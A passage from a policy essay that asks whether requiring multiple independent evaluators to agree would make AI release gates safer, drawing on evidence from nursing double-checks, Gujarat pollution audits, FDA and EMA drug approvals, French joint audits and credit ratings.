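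Double-checking looked more useful where it was voluntary. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these doses, and the errors that occurred tended to be less serious. One possible explanation is that people check properly when they see a reason to. But the study was observational, so the nurses who asked for a second check may simply have been more careful or less busy.

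Other research doesn't settle whether double checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies of widely varying quality, ten of them observational. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a low perceived risk among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. It also warns that a completed record doesn't prove that anyone checked independently.

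Seeing the developer's own results or another evaluator's favourable report, for example, could just as easily prime an AI evaluator to clear a model. Evaluators have less excuse for this than nurses, because they have days or weeks to do the work.

### Auditors who no longer depended on the polluter

A judge who examines the evidence alone can still report something false. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit yearly audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

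Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a reformed audit system. An outside body randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits known as back-checks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

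For comparison, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at some of the factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

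The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, but telling the truth was bad for business under the old system, which is very direct evidence of capture.

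The back-checks are the part of the reform that most resembles a second evaluator, but the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement they caused, because every reformed factory got random auditor assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Duflo and colleagues expect that back-checks alone would have been weak, because factories that could still choose their auditors would have kept giving work to lenient ones. Side payments could easily have undermined higher pay without back-checks. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors with too little money to do the measurements. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped separately, but that evidence does not come from the experiment's randomization.

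The Gujarat experiment therefore supports a package in which the regulator controls who judges, what they earn and whether anyone repeats their work. It does not prove that a second judge alone cuts false reports by 80 percent. Within that package, repeating a fifth of the measurements was enough. A release gate might similarly have one well-paid, randomly assigned evaluator for each danger and a second team that repeats a random sample of its tests. That could cost much less than three full evaluations. However, frontier models are few and a single false clearance could do great harm, so a regulator might want to repeat far more than a fifth of the tests. Some false reports also persisted in Gujarat, and polluting factories differ greatly from AI laboratories.

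### Tasks with and without a right answer

A second judge was most useful when it examined the original evidence and made different mistakes from the first. Three programs that had each processed the same radar data did much better than a single program, even though they shared many faults. Two nurses who worked from one nurse's reading did not clearly do better than a single nurse. In Gujarat, auditors already worked separately from the factories' staff, but they also needed a reason to report what they found.

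Most of these tasks had right answers against which researchers could count errors. Knight and Leveson had a reference program, Westbrook and colleagues had the patients' records, and Duflo and colleagues had fresh measurements from the same outlets. In breast screening, a biopsy can settle whether a recalled woman has cancer, and later diagnoses reveal some of the cases that both readers missed. The experiments on conference reviewing had no comparable standard, so they could measure disagreement but not error.

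A release decision usually lacks a right answer too. Whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on values, and the absence of a disaster does not prove that the model was safe to release. But some of the narrower questions behind the decision do have right answers. When UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, another team with access to the same version could have tested whether it worked. Evaluators can therefore often prove that a specific fault exists, but failing to find one does not prove that there are none.

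This difference affects how a panel should handle a split. If one of three evaluators objects because of a fault that the other two can reproduce, they have little reason to outvote it, whatever the value of k. If the evaluators agree on the test results but disagree about how much risk to accept, further testing may not resolve the disagreement, and the rule has to specify whose judgement prevails.

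Regulators could also create test cases with known answers by planting a dangerous behaviour in a model and recording which evaluators find it. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the miss rates would be approximate. But with enough trials, regulators could estimate how often three evaluators all miss the same fault, which they can't learn by counting how often the evaluators agree on real models.

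## The record of drug regulation

Drug approval is the usual model for AI release gates. In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a public agency has approved it, and the company has to supply the evidence. But few laws require several agencies to agree. One agency normally decides, with second opinions from its own staff or from advisers whom it can overrule. The history of drug regulation is therefore only indirect evidence about agreement requirements, though it includes many drugs that two agencies judged separately and some that an agency approved after its own advisers voted against them.

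### How the American and European agencies decide

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists reviews each application. Most of them answer different questions, such as how quickly the body clears the drug or whether the factory can make it reliably. But a physician and a statistician both examine the same trials to judge whether the drug works. They write separate reviews and may reach opposite conclusions. A senior official then decides, and neither reviewer has a veto.

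The FDA can also put questions to an advisory committee of outside experts and some patient, consumer and industry representatives. The committee usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote, as Daval, Teng and colleagues explain in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). The FDA also influences who votes by adding temporary members for particular meetings. Temporary members made up half of the participants from 2017 to 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' recommendations 87.5 percent of the time and the permanent members' 80.7 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

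The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has two teams assess each new medicine it reviews. Its committee for human medicines, whose members come mostly from national regulators, appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur from different countries. According to EMA, each leads a team that assesses the application independently and writes its own report. Peer reviewers check the reasoning in both reports, the other members comment, and the committee discusses the case. A major objection that the company cannot resolve rules out approval. The committee reaches a unanimous recommendation in 90 percent of cases and otherwise follows the majority. The European Commission then makes the legally binding decision.

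Writing separate reports before any discussion helps keep the assessors independent. But members vote after months of discussion, and their final view can differ from the first reports, so the 90 percent figure does not show how often separate assessors agree.

Separate reports also take a lot of work. When Covid-19 strained the national agencies, EMA temporarily had the co-rapporteur critique the rapporteur's first report instead of writing a separate one. EMA said this kept the evaluation robust. Still, reading a colleague's report first may sway a reviewer, much as hearing the dose first may sway a nurse who is checking it.

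Many older or generic medicines take another route, in which one EU country assesses the drug and the others recognize its decision. Another country can refuse only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. If the countries cannot settle the dispute within 60 days, they refer it to EMA's committee, and the Commission's decision then binds all of them. One country's objection can therefore trigger a fuller review but cannot permanently block the drug by itself. An AI release gate could treat a dissenting evaluator the same way, which would mistakenly hold back fewer models but take longer.

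### Several trials or several evaluators

Drug regulators have traditionally relied more on repeated trials than on repeated reviews. For decades the FDA normally expected two pivotal trials, the main studies a company uses to show that its drug works. An inert substance has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial by luck in one trial, but only about a 0.06 percent chance (0.025 × 0.025) of doing so in both of two independent trials.

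A second evaluator who reads the same trial cannot protect against a chance result. If an inert drug looks effective because healthier patients happened to end up in the treatment group, ten statisticians could check the calculation and all find it correct. Extra readers might still catch a mistake in the analysis or a poor choice of comparison treatment. Three evaluators who review an AI developer's own test of biological capabilities are like three readers of one trial, but if each runs its own test, they are closer to three trials.

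In February 2026 the FDA made one pivotal trial its default for approving a drug. Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). Companies still need confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. American law has allowed this combination since 1997. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 did so with one pivotal trial.

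Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology gives regulators other ways to tell whether a drug works, while a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They also point out that several trials can all mislead if they share a poor control group or a dubious measure of benefit. They are right that a second trial with the same design would not fix this common-cause failure. But a second trial does reduce errors due to chance, by a factor of 40 in their example, and they offer no measurement showing that confirmatory evidence does as well. The FDA may still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has a weakness. Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) that former senior officials worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

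Requiring two successes also blocks some drugs that work. If an effective drug succeeds in each trial 90 percent of the time, it passes both only 81 percent of the time. When one trial succeeds and the other fails, a regulator cannot tell from these results alone which one was due to chance. The FDA faced this problem with aducanumab.

### Aducanumab

Biogen developed aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, to clear plaques of a protein called amyloid beta from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It ran two large trials and stopped both in 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the drug had declined more slowly in one trial, Study 302, but not in the other, Study 301.

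Biogen and the FDA then analyzed the results together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of a congressional investigation, criticized how closely they collaborated. According to Advisory Board (2023), they had at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, and the FDA failed to properly document at least 66 of the calls and emails.

The FDA's clinical and statistical reviewers made separate judgements of the same evidence and disagreed sharply on the most important question. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* argues that the statistical review drew several wrong inferences and that the clinical review played down the failed trial too much.

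The advisory committee heard about that disagreement through a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen wrote together for its November 2020 meeting. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the document gave less weight to the concerns of the FDA's statisticians. An internal FDA review later concluded that a joint document had been inappropriate when the reviewers disagreed so much. Ten committee members still voted that it was not reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain.

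The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, which Dunn, the head of its neuroscience office, explained to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021). Accelerated approval lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, and the FDA judged this reasonably likely to slow the disease. In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, acknowledged that the committee had not discussed accelerated approval. Congressional investigators found that the agency had considered the drug under the ordinary pathway for nine months, then switched after a three-week review (Medical Xpress, 2022).

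The FDA thus got around the committee's unfavourable answer by changing the question. The committee had decided whether the trials showed a benefit to patients, but nobody asked it whether plaque removal would predict one. Three members had resigned by September. A rule requiring AI evaluators to agree would have the same weakness if a developer or regulator could reword the question after an evaluator had objected. To prevent this, the same evaluators would have to review the model again whenever the question changed.

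The European Medicines Agency (EMA) came to the opposite conclusion six months later. In *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021), it accepted that the drug reduced amyloid but said the link to clinical improvement was not established. It was also concerned about brain scans that showed possible swelling or bleeding. Biogen asked for a re-examination, then withdrew its application in April 2022, after EMA's committee indicated that the data would not support approval.

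The FDA had required a further trial to verify the benefit, with up to nine years to finish it (*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the timetable). Biogen ended that trial early and dropped the drug to concentrate on others, a decision it said was unrelated to safety or efficacy (Biogen, 2024). Requiring both agencies to agree would have kept aducanumab off the market, but it is unclear whether that would have prevented an error, because the trial that might have shown whether the drug worked was never completed.

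### Lecanemab

Biogen kept lecanemab (Leqembi), which it sells with the Japanese company Eisai. Lecanemab also removes amyloid, but its main trial gave a clearer result. Over 18 months, patients' scores on an 18-point dementia scale worsened by 1.21 points with the drug and 1.66 with a placebo. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 and converted this to traditional approval in July, after the trial showed slower cognitive decline (Alzheimer's News Today, *Biogen discontinues Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm to focus on Leqembi*).

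In July 2024, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended against approving the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. The committee agreed that the drug slowed the disease a little, but did not think the benefit justified the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Eisai, the drug's developer, asked for a re-examination, which under European rules is led by a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur, the committee members responsible for the assessment.

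That November the committee recommended approval for a smaller group of patients, leaving out people with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that makes the side effects more likely. In that group, 8.9 percent of treated patients had brain swelling, compared with 12.6 percent of all treated patients. The Commission authorized the drug on those terms in April 2025.

The agencies disagreed about whether aducanumab worked at all. With lecanemab, they accepted the same trial result but disagreed about how much risk was justified to slow patients' decline by less than half a point on the trial's rating scale. More testing might not have settled that dispute. Limiting who could take the drug resolved it, though authorization came nearly nine months after the refusal. An AI evaluator could likewise oppose a general release but approve the model for vetted customers, and a simple count of yes and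 no votes would not record that position.

### When the FDA overrules its advisers

The committee that reviewed aducanumab was unusually united. The FDA generally follows its advisers. Daval and colleagues examined all 409 meetings of the agency's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 88 percent of the 298 votes they could compare with a later decision.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. By contrast, Daval and colleagues later found that the FDA was usually more lenient when it disagreed.

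The results probably differ mainly because the teams waited different lengths of time. Zhang's team counted what the FDA had done within a year. Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs show how much the result changes after that.

| Time of comparison | Approved after a vote in favour | Approved after a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
| By November 2022 | 142 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

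One year after the votes, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that the committees supported and approved eight that they opposed, so it was stricter than the committees in 73 percent of disagreements. By November 2022, that share had fallen to 20 percent, leaving out eight votes that a second vote replaced. The typical drug approved after a vote against it had waited 700 days, compared with 74 days after a vote in favour. Many of the approvals that followed a vote against the drug may have rested on new evidence, so they do not all count as overruling the committee.

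If the FDA had needed the committee's agreement, it would have had to ask the committee again before approving those 20 drugs. It did ask again about eight other drugs. The committee had first voted against six of them, and it changed its mind about all six. This suggests that a binding vote would often have delayed a drug without stopping it. However, the FDA presumably went back when it expected a better answer, so committees might not have accepted the 20 drugs.

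The high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. The committee may persuade the FDA, or it may only predict what the FDA was already going to do. Daval and colleagues add a third possibility, that the FDA arranges the committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also chooses when to seek advice, and it held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An adviser gives weak protection if the decision-maker can choose not to consult it, even if the decision-maker nearly always follows the advice it gets.

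### When two agencies judge the same drug

The FDA and the EMA decide separately on many of the same drugs, and neither can overrule the other. Kashoki and colleagues, a team from both agencies, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and found that they agreed more than 90 percent of the time (Brennan, *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, 2019). The FDA at first turned down eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA at first turned down one that the FDA approved, but those differences later disappeared. In the final decisions, the EMA approved two drugs that the FDA did not.

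Much of the early disagreement came from timing. Companies often applied to the FDA first, and by the time EMA saw the application they had more trials or longer follow-up. For most of the drugs that the FDA approved on a second attempt, the company had by then submitted the same additional data that EMA had already seen. According to EMA, though, the most common reason for different decisions overall was that the agencies reached different conclusions about efficacy, followed by differences in the clinical data.

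Agreement above 90 percent could arise largely by chance, because most drugs that reach this stage get approved. Two agencies that each approved 95 percent of applications at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time. The agencies also work together through joint groups on cancer drugs, statistics, rare diseases and other subjects, and EMA thinks this cooperation helps explain the agreement. Cooperation may well improve both agencies' decisions, but it also means that a drug approved by both has not passed two fully independent checks.

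Drugs that one agency did not approve provide a better test. *New drug submissions in Canada* found ten drugs whose submissions were rejected or withdrawn in Canada and that EMA had also reviewed. EMA approved six and rejected two, and companies withdrew the other two. Ten drugs are too few for a reliable percentage, and the researchers could confirm that both agencies had seen the same information in only five cases. Two of those five still had different outcomes.

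Regulators can also reach different conclusions from the same trial. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because, in one trial, patients who took it made fewer hospital visits for painful crises. EMA's committee considered that the main study did not show that glutamine reduced either crises or visits. Sometimes the agencies receive different numbers for the same trial. In one comparison of 19 trials, 13 had different efficacy values in the American and European submissions, and six of those differed by more than 10 percent, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. An AI developer could also give two evaluators different versions of a model, so a release rule based on their verdicts would have to include a check that they judged the same one.

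Later evidence on ataluren, one of the two drugs on which Kashoki and colleagues found a lasting split, gives some support to the stricter agency's decision. Europe approved the drug, as Translarna, for a muscle-wasting disease in boys. EMA's *Translarna* reports that, after more trials, the agency concluded that the drug's effectiveness "has not been confirmed" and recommended against renewing its authorization. A rule requiring both agencies to agree would have kept ataluren from patients throughout. Across all 107 applications, the rule would have changed the final outcome for two drugs and delayed about nine others that both agencies eventually accepted.

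### What delay costs

Patients who die waiting for a drug are harder to count than patients harmed by a bad one. Economists have debated this problem, often under the name "drug lag", since Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman studied a 1962 law that required American companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards, and he found little sign that the law had disproportionately screened out ineffective ones. He estimated that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have.

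Critics replied that the supply of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. The size of Peltzman's estimate is therefore doubtful, but his method of counting lost benefits along with prevented harms is sound. If the published record of an AI release requirement included only the dangers evaluators had caught, it would overstate the requirement's value.

A second agency's approval can take a long time. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, compared 73 cancer drugs that both the FDA and the EMA approved between 2003 and 2016. The median review took 183 days at the FDA and 356 at the EMA, and 71 of the drugs reached the American market first. For breast cancer drugs, *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found a median lag of about 12 months between the two approvals, even though the agencies' decisions since 2009 had been the same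 or very similar. If American patients had needed both approvals, most would have waited much longer for these drugs.

Governments can limit delay by setting deadlines for reviews, but deadlines may lead to mistakes. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for others, and the odds of a later serious label warning were 4.4 times as high.

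Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimates are very uncertain, and FDA officials disputed some of the underlying data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so cluster before the deadline. But if haste is even part of the explanation, it could also affect a panel of AI evaluators. Three evaluators working towards the same launch date would all be in a hurry and might all skip the same slow test.

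The amount of delay worth accepting depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates the best false-positive rate, meaning the chance of approving an ineffective drug, by weighing the harm of that error against the harm of rejecting an effective drug. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, the best rate by its estimate was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent. These estimates drew on decades of data about how diseases harm patients, and regulators weighing the same two errors for AI models have no comparable data for most of the dangers they worry about.

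### Sharing the work

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that separate reviews with different requirements in each country can also force companies to run extra trials, which raises costs and slows access to medicines. Regulators have responded by sharing work.

The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019 with the Australian and Canadian agencies, and several others have joined since. A company submits a cancer drug to the participating agencies at about the same time. Their reviewers discuss the application and can exchange assessments, but each agency makes its own decision. Under a reliance procedure that Britain introduced in 2024, its regulator can go further and base an approval on one from a trusted agency, such as the FDA or EMA. In the simplest cases, it aims to decide within 60 days.

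When one drug agency relies on another's assessment, patients get access sooner, but the second approval adds little protection against the first agency's mistakes. The second agency can still help by checking whether the analysis fits its own patients, and it may save enough time to examine other drugs more carefully.

Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, examined 36 uses of new cancer drugs that the FDA approved first, on early evidence, between 2019 and 2023. By January 2025, EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. A missing approval may only mean that the company had not applied or the review had not finished. Australia, one of the first Orbis partners, stayed closest to the FDA. It used its own early-approval route for 15 of its 20 approvals and mostly analysed the same trials in the same way as the FDA. EMA tended to wait for more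 data, with a median of 136 extra days of results. Japan used its standard route for all but one drug and asked for analyses of Japanese patients.

Australia may have agreed with the FDA because both were right, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how much either relied on the other's work. Still, Europe's later data could reveal a problem that a second reading of the FDA's early results could not. AI evaluators who want to save time could therefore share resources that are costly to set up and unlikely to bias a verdict, such as secure computers, but keep their tests and conclusions separate until each has reported.

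### Where AI models differ from drugs

A drug regulator judges a fixed product. Patients take the same molecule that the company tested, and the manufacturer needs permission for important changes. AI developers, by contrast, change models during testing and after release. For example, SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days into an 18-day assessment. Users also change what a model can do by connecting it to new tools. An approval would therefore expire almost at once if it covered only the tested version, and would be of little value if it covered every later version.

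Drug trials can also more directly measure the outcomes regulators care about than AI evaluations can. A company can randomly assign cancer patients to a drug or a placebo and count how many in each group survive. Evaluators can't run a trial to see whether releasing a model leads to a pandemic, so they use substitutes, such as the model's score on difficult questions about viruses. Like the amyloid scans in the aducanumab trials, this score is an indirect measure. Even if two evaluators separately got the same score, it would still be unclear how well it predicts the harm.

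Drugs and AI models also differ in timescale. Developing a drug easily takes more than seven years, according to Prasad and Makary, and the agency's review adds months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a European-style review of GPT-5.5 lasting nearly a year would still have been under way when its successor arrived. Also, once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall it the way a regulator can take a dangerous drug off the market.

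In these respects, AI evaluation is closer to an earlier stage of drug development, when regulators use preliminary results to decide whether a promising drug deserves extra help and a faster review. Both agencies have programmes for this. *Considering Global Development?* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) compared 151 requests that companies had made to both agencies for the same use. The agencies gave the same answer in 93 cases, or 62 percent. The published figures imply that they would have agreed about half the time if they had decided at random at their actual approval rates.

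Of the 58 splits, 24 arose because the companies had submitted different data, the programmes had different rules, or different treatments were already available in the two regions. Leaving those out raises the agreement to 73 percent. In the other 34 cases, Hanaizi and colleagues found no reason except that experts had interpreted the same data differently. Seven of these were cancer drugs, all of which the FDA accepted and EMA turned down. That looks like a consistent difference in how much evidence each agency wanted, which further testing of a particular drug would not remove.

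If regulators decide wrongly at this stage, a company loses some help and some time. An AI evaluator often has to work with equally preliminary evidence, but a model it clears could reach millions of people within days. If experienced drug regulators with established procedures disagree this often on early data, AI evaluators who must all agree will probably hold back many models that a different panel would have cleared. Agreeing beforehand on how much evidence is enough could prevent some of these disagreements.

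## Joint audits, credit ratings, aircraft and medical devices

French law requires two audit firms to examine a listed company's accounts and sign a single opinion. This shared opinion is perhaps the closest established parallel to requiring two evaluators to clear an AI model. Bond issuers, aircraft makers and medical device companies also have several possible evaluators, but under looser rules. A bond issuer can buy an extra rating, an aviation authority can rely on another authority's findings, and a device maker chooses its own certifier.

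### Two auditors and one opinion

An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts accurately describe its finances. The company pays for the audit, although investors and lenders depend on it most. France has required two auditors for listed companies since 1966. *Joint Audit in France* (2022), in which the French audit regulator H3C defends the system, attributes the rule to significant deficiencies in auditing and company management. Denmark had a similar rule from 1930 until the end of 2004.

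In a French joint audit, two firms plan the work together, divide the checks between them, review each other's files and sign a single report. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) reserves the term "double audit" for two firms that each audit the whole company. In a joint audit, one firm might count the stock in the warehouses while the other confirms what customers owe. The second firm can notice a skipped step or a weak conclusion in the first firm's file, but probably not a false count that looks right on paper. A joint audit resembles having two AI evaluators test for different dangers and then read each other's reports.

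The two audit firms also don't have to agree. If they differ, their report sets out both opinions, and investors decide what to make of them. A release gate, by contrast, has to produce a decision on whether to release the model, even when the evaluators disagree.

### How the Danish rule wore away

Danish law did not specify how the two firms should share the work. In one survey cited by H3C, a single firm received more than 80 percent of the fees in over half of the audits. H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, which summarizes an academic comparison of the two countries, describes extreme cases in which one firm did the entire audit, while the other, known as the "lunch auditor", attended a few meetings, read the plan and a summary, and signed. Such cases were apparently not widespread.

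Companies could also replace their auditors. Nordisk Fjer, a Danish company at the centre of an accounting scandal, changed auditors eight times between 1984 and 1990.

The Danish parliament voted in 2001 to end the joint audit requirement, with effect from 2005. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, the reasons were unnecessary cost and a belief that one auditor could form a more complete view of a company. In 2005, 68 percent of listed companies chose a single auditor, rising to 98 percent by 2019. Evidently few managers thought a second auditor was worth the fee. This is weak evidence that the second auditor was useless, because an audit mainly protects investors and some managers may have preferred less scrutiny.

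France had similar trouble. A 1993 report found that about a fifth of the 100 largest French companies had two auditors from the same network, and the profession banned such pairs that year. Under later rules on the division of work, H3C presumes an audit is balanced if neither firm takes more than 60 percent of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one takes more than 70 percent. Each firm must also understand the whole company, assess its main risks and keep evidence that it reviewed the other's work. Inspectors check all of this, and H3C believes the vast majority of joint audits are now balanced and effective.

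It is less clear that splitting the work evenly itself improves an audit. *Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) estimated each firm's share of the work from its share of the fees, and found no significant relationship between that split and audit quality among French listed companies. A firm can bill for 40 percent of the hours without challenging anything. For AI evaluators, a regulator would probably do better to specify which tests each one must run itself than how many hours each must spend.

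### Pairing a strong firm with a weak one

In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modelled how hard auditors work when one large firm audits alone, when two large firms share the audit, and when a large firm shares it with a small one. In their model, a large firm can produce precise evidence more cheaply than a small one and bears more of the loss if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

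A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each unit of precision saves the auditors 12 in expected lawsuits and lost reputation. Producing h units costs a large firm h²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last, and a firm stops when the next unit would cost more than it saves that firm. A large firm working alone bears the whole loss and produces 12 units. Two large firms splitting the loss equally each save only 6 per unit, so each produces 6.

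If the large firm is paired with a small one that has twice the costs, and the large firm bears two-thirds of the loss, the large firm saves 8 per unit and produces 8 units. The small firm saves 4 per unit but produces only 2 units because its costs rise twice as fast.

| Auditors | Precision from each | Total precision | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Two large firms | 6 and 6 | 12 | 36 |
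| One large, one small | 8 and 2 | 10 | 36 |

Deng and colleagues likewise found that two large firms produce evidence as precise as one large firm does, at lower fees, while a large firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence. Their fee result leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms. The mixed pair mattered in practice because the European Commission was then considering making large companies hire at least one firm from outside the four biggest networks, to increase competition in auditing. The model suggests that this requirement might have made audits worse.

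The problem arises because the firms share the loss. If two large firms each stood to lose the full 12 per unit, each would produce 12 units, for a total of 24. French law partly prevents this sharing. When two auditors issue a joint opinion, an injured investor can claim full compensation from either, but the auditor who pays can then recover the other's share. AI evaluators would each have more to lose if they published separate verdicts under their own names than if they signed a joint report.

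The calculation also treats one firm's evidence as a perfect substitute for the other's, so it leaves out the benefit of different methods. But if capable AI evaluators are scarce, a rule requiring a second evaluator could pair an experienced organization with a novice that relies on it.

### What joint audits cost and whether they help

Denmark's repeal of mandatory joint audits allowed researchers to compare joint and single audits in the same country. *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010. It found that joint audits were associated with higher fees, though the difference shrank over time. It found no significant relationship between joint audits and abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither cash flows nor its normal business readily explains.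 Large abnormal accruals can indicate that managers are manipulating profits.

*From joint to single audits* also found no difference in abnormal accruals between Danish companies audited by one of the four biggest firms alone and those with joint audits that included at least one of the four. Most of the finance chiefs it surveyed saw no difference in quality, but auditors check the finance chiefs' own accounts.

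Two studies from one small country do not settle the question, even though their results agree. Abnormal accruals are an indirect measure, and failing to find a significant effect does not rule out a modest one. In some Danish joint audits, the two auditors also barely shared the work. The evidence therefore suggests that Denmark lost little by dropping a loosely enforced rule, not that a second auditor never helps.

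Research on France is divided. Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021) found similar accruals at French companies and their European peers, and some evidence that French companies were more likely to report profits just above a target, which can mean managers adjusted the figures to reach it. Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, reached the opposite conclusion from a large European sample. They found that France's higher fees coincided with lower audit risk, roughly the chance that auditors approve accounts containing a serious error. They also cited French auditors' greater readiness to warn that a company might not survive, but more warnings are an improvement only if enough of them are justified. France also differs from its neighbours in other ways, such as giving auditors fixed six-year terms.

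Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that in Sweden, where companies could choose whether to have two auditors, those that did had lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings. As with the nurses who asked for a second check on a dose, the companies that chose two auditors may have been more careful to begin with.

H3C says that problems at two companies, Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud, came to light because each had two auditors. These are useful examples of what a second firm can do, but H3C is a regulator defending its own system and has little reason to count the problems that both auditors missed. *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a fact sheet from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), calls the evidence unclear.

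The extra cost of a joint audit is easier to estimate. H3C cites increases of 10 to 30 percent. IFAC found that audits of large French companies cost 10 to 28 percent more than those of comparable British companies, except among the very largest. The increases are modest because the two audit firms split the work. Three AI evaluators who each ran a full set of tests could cost nearly three times as much as one.

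Joint audits may also help smaller firms gain experience. Six firms audit France's largest companies, and fifteen others help audit the next tier. Yet the five biggest networks earned 88 percent of the fees from public-interest companies (such as listed companies and banks) in 2018. Requiring several AI evaluators might similarly give new ones work without making them equal to the established ones.

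### A third credit rating as a tie-breaker

A company that issues bonds usually pays agencies to rate how likely it is to repay. Ratings above a certain line count as investment grade and those below it as high yield, or junk. The line matters because many pension funds are allowed to hold few or no junk bonds, and an American life insurer had to set aside over three times as much capital for a bond one category below the line as for one just above it.

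During the 2000s, many regulators and investors used the lower rating if a bond had two and the middle rating if it had three. A bond with two ratings therefore met a required grade only if both agencies gave it at least that grade, as under a 2-of-2 rule. If they disagreed, the company issuing the bond could buy a third rating, which changed the rule to 2-of-3. The third rating could raise the rating that regulators and investors used but never lower it, because the middle of three ratings cannot be below the lower of the original two.

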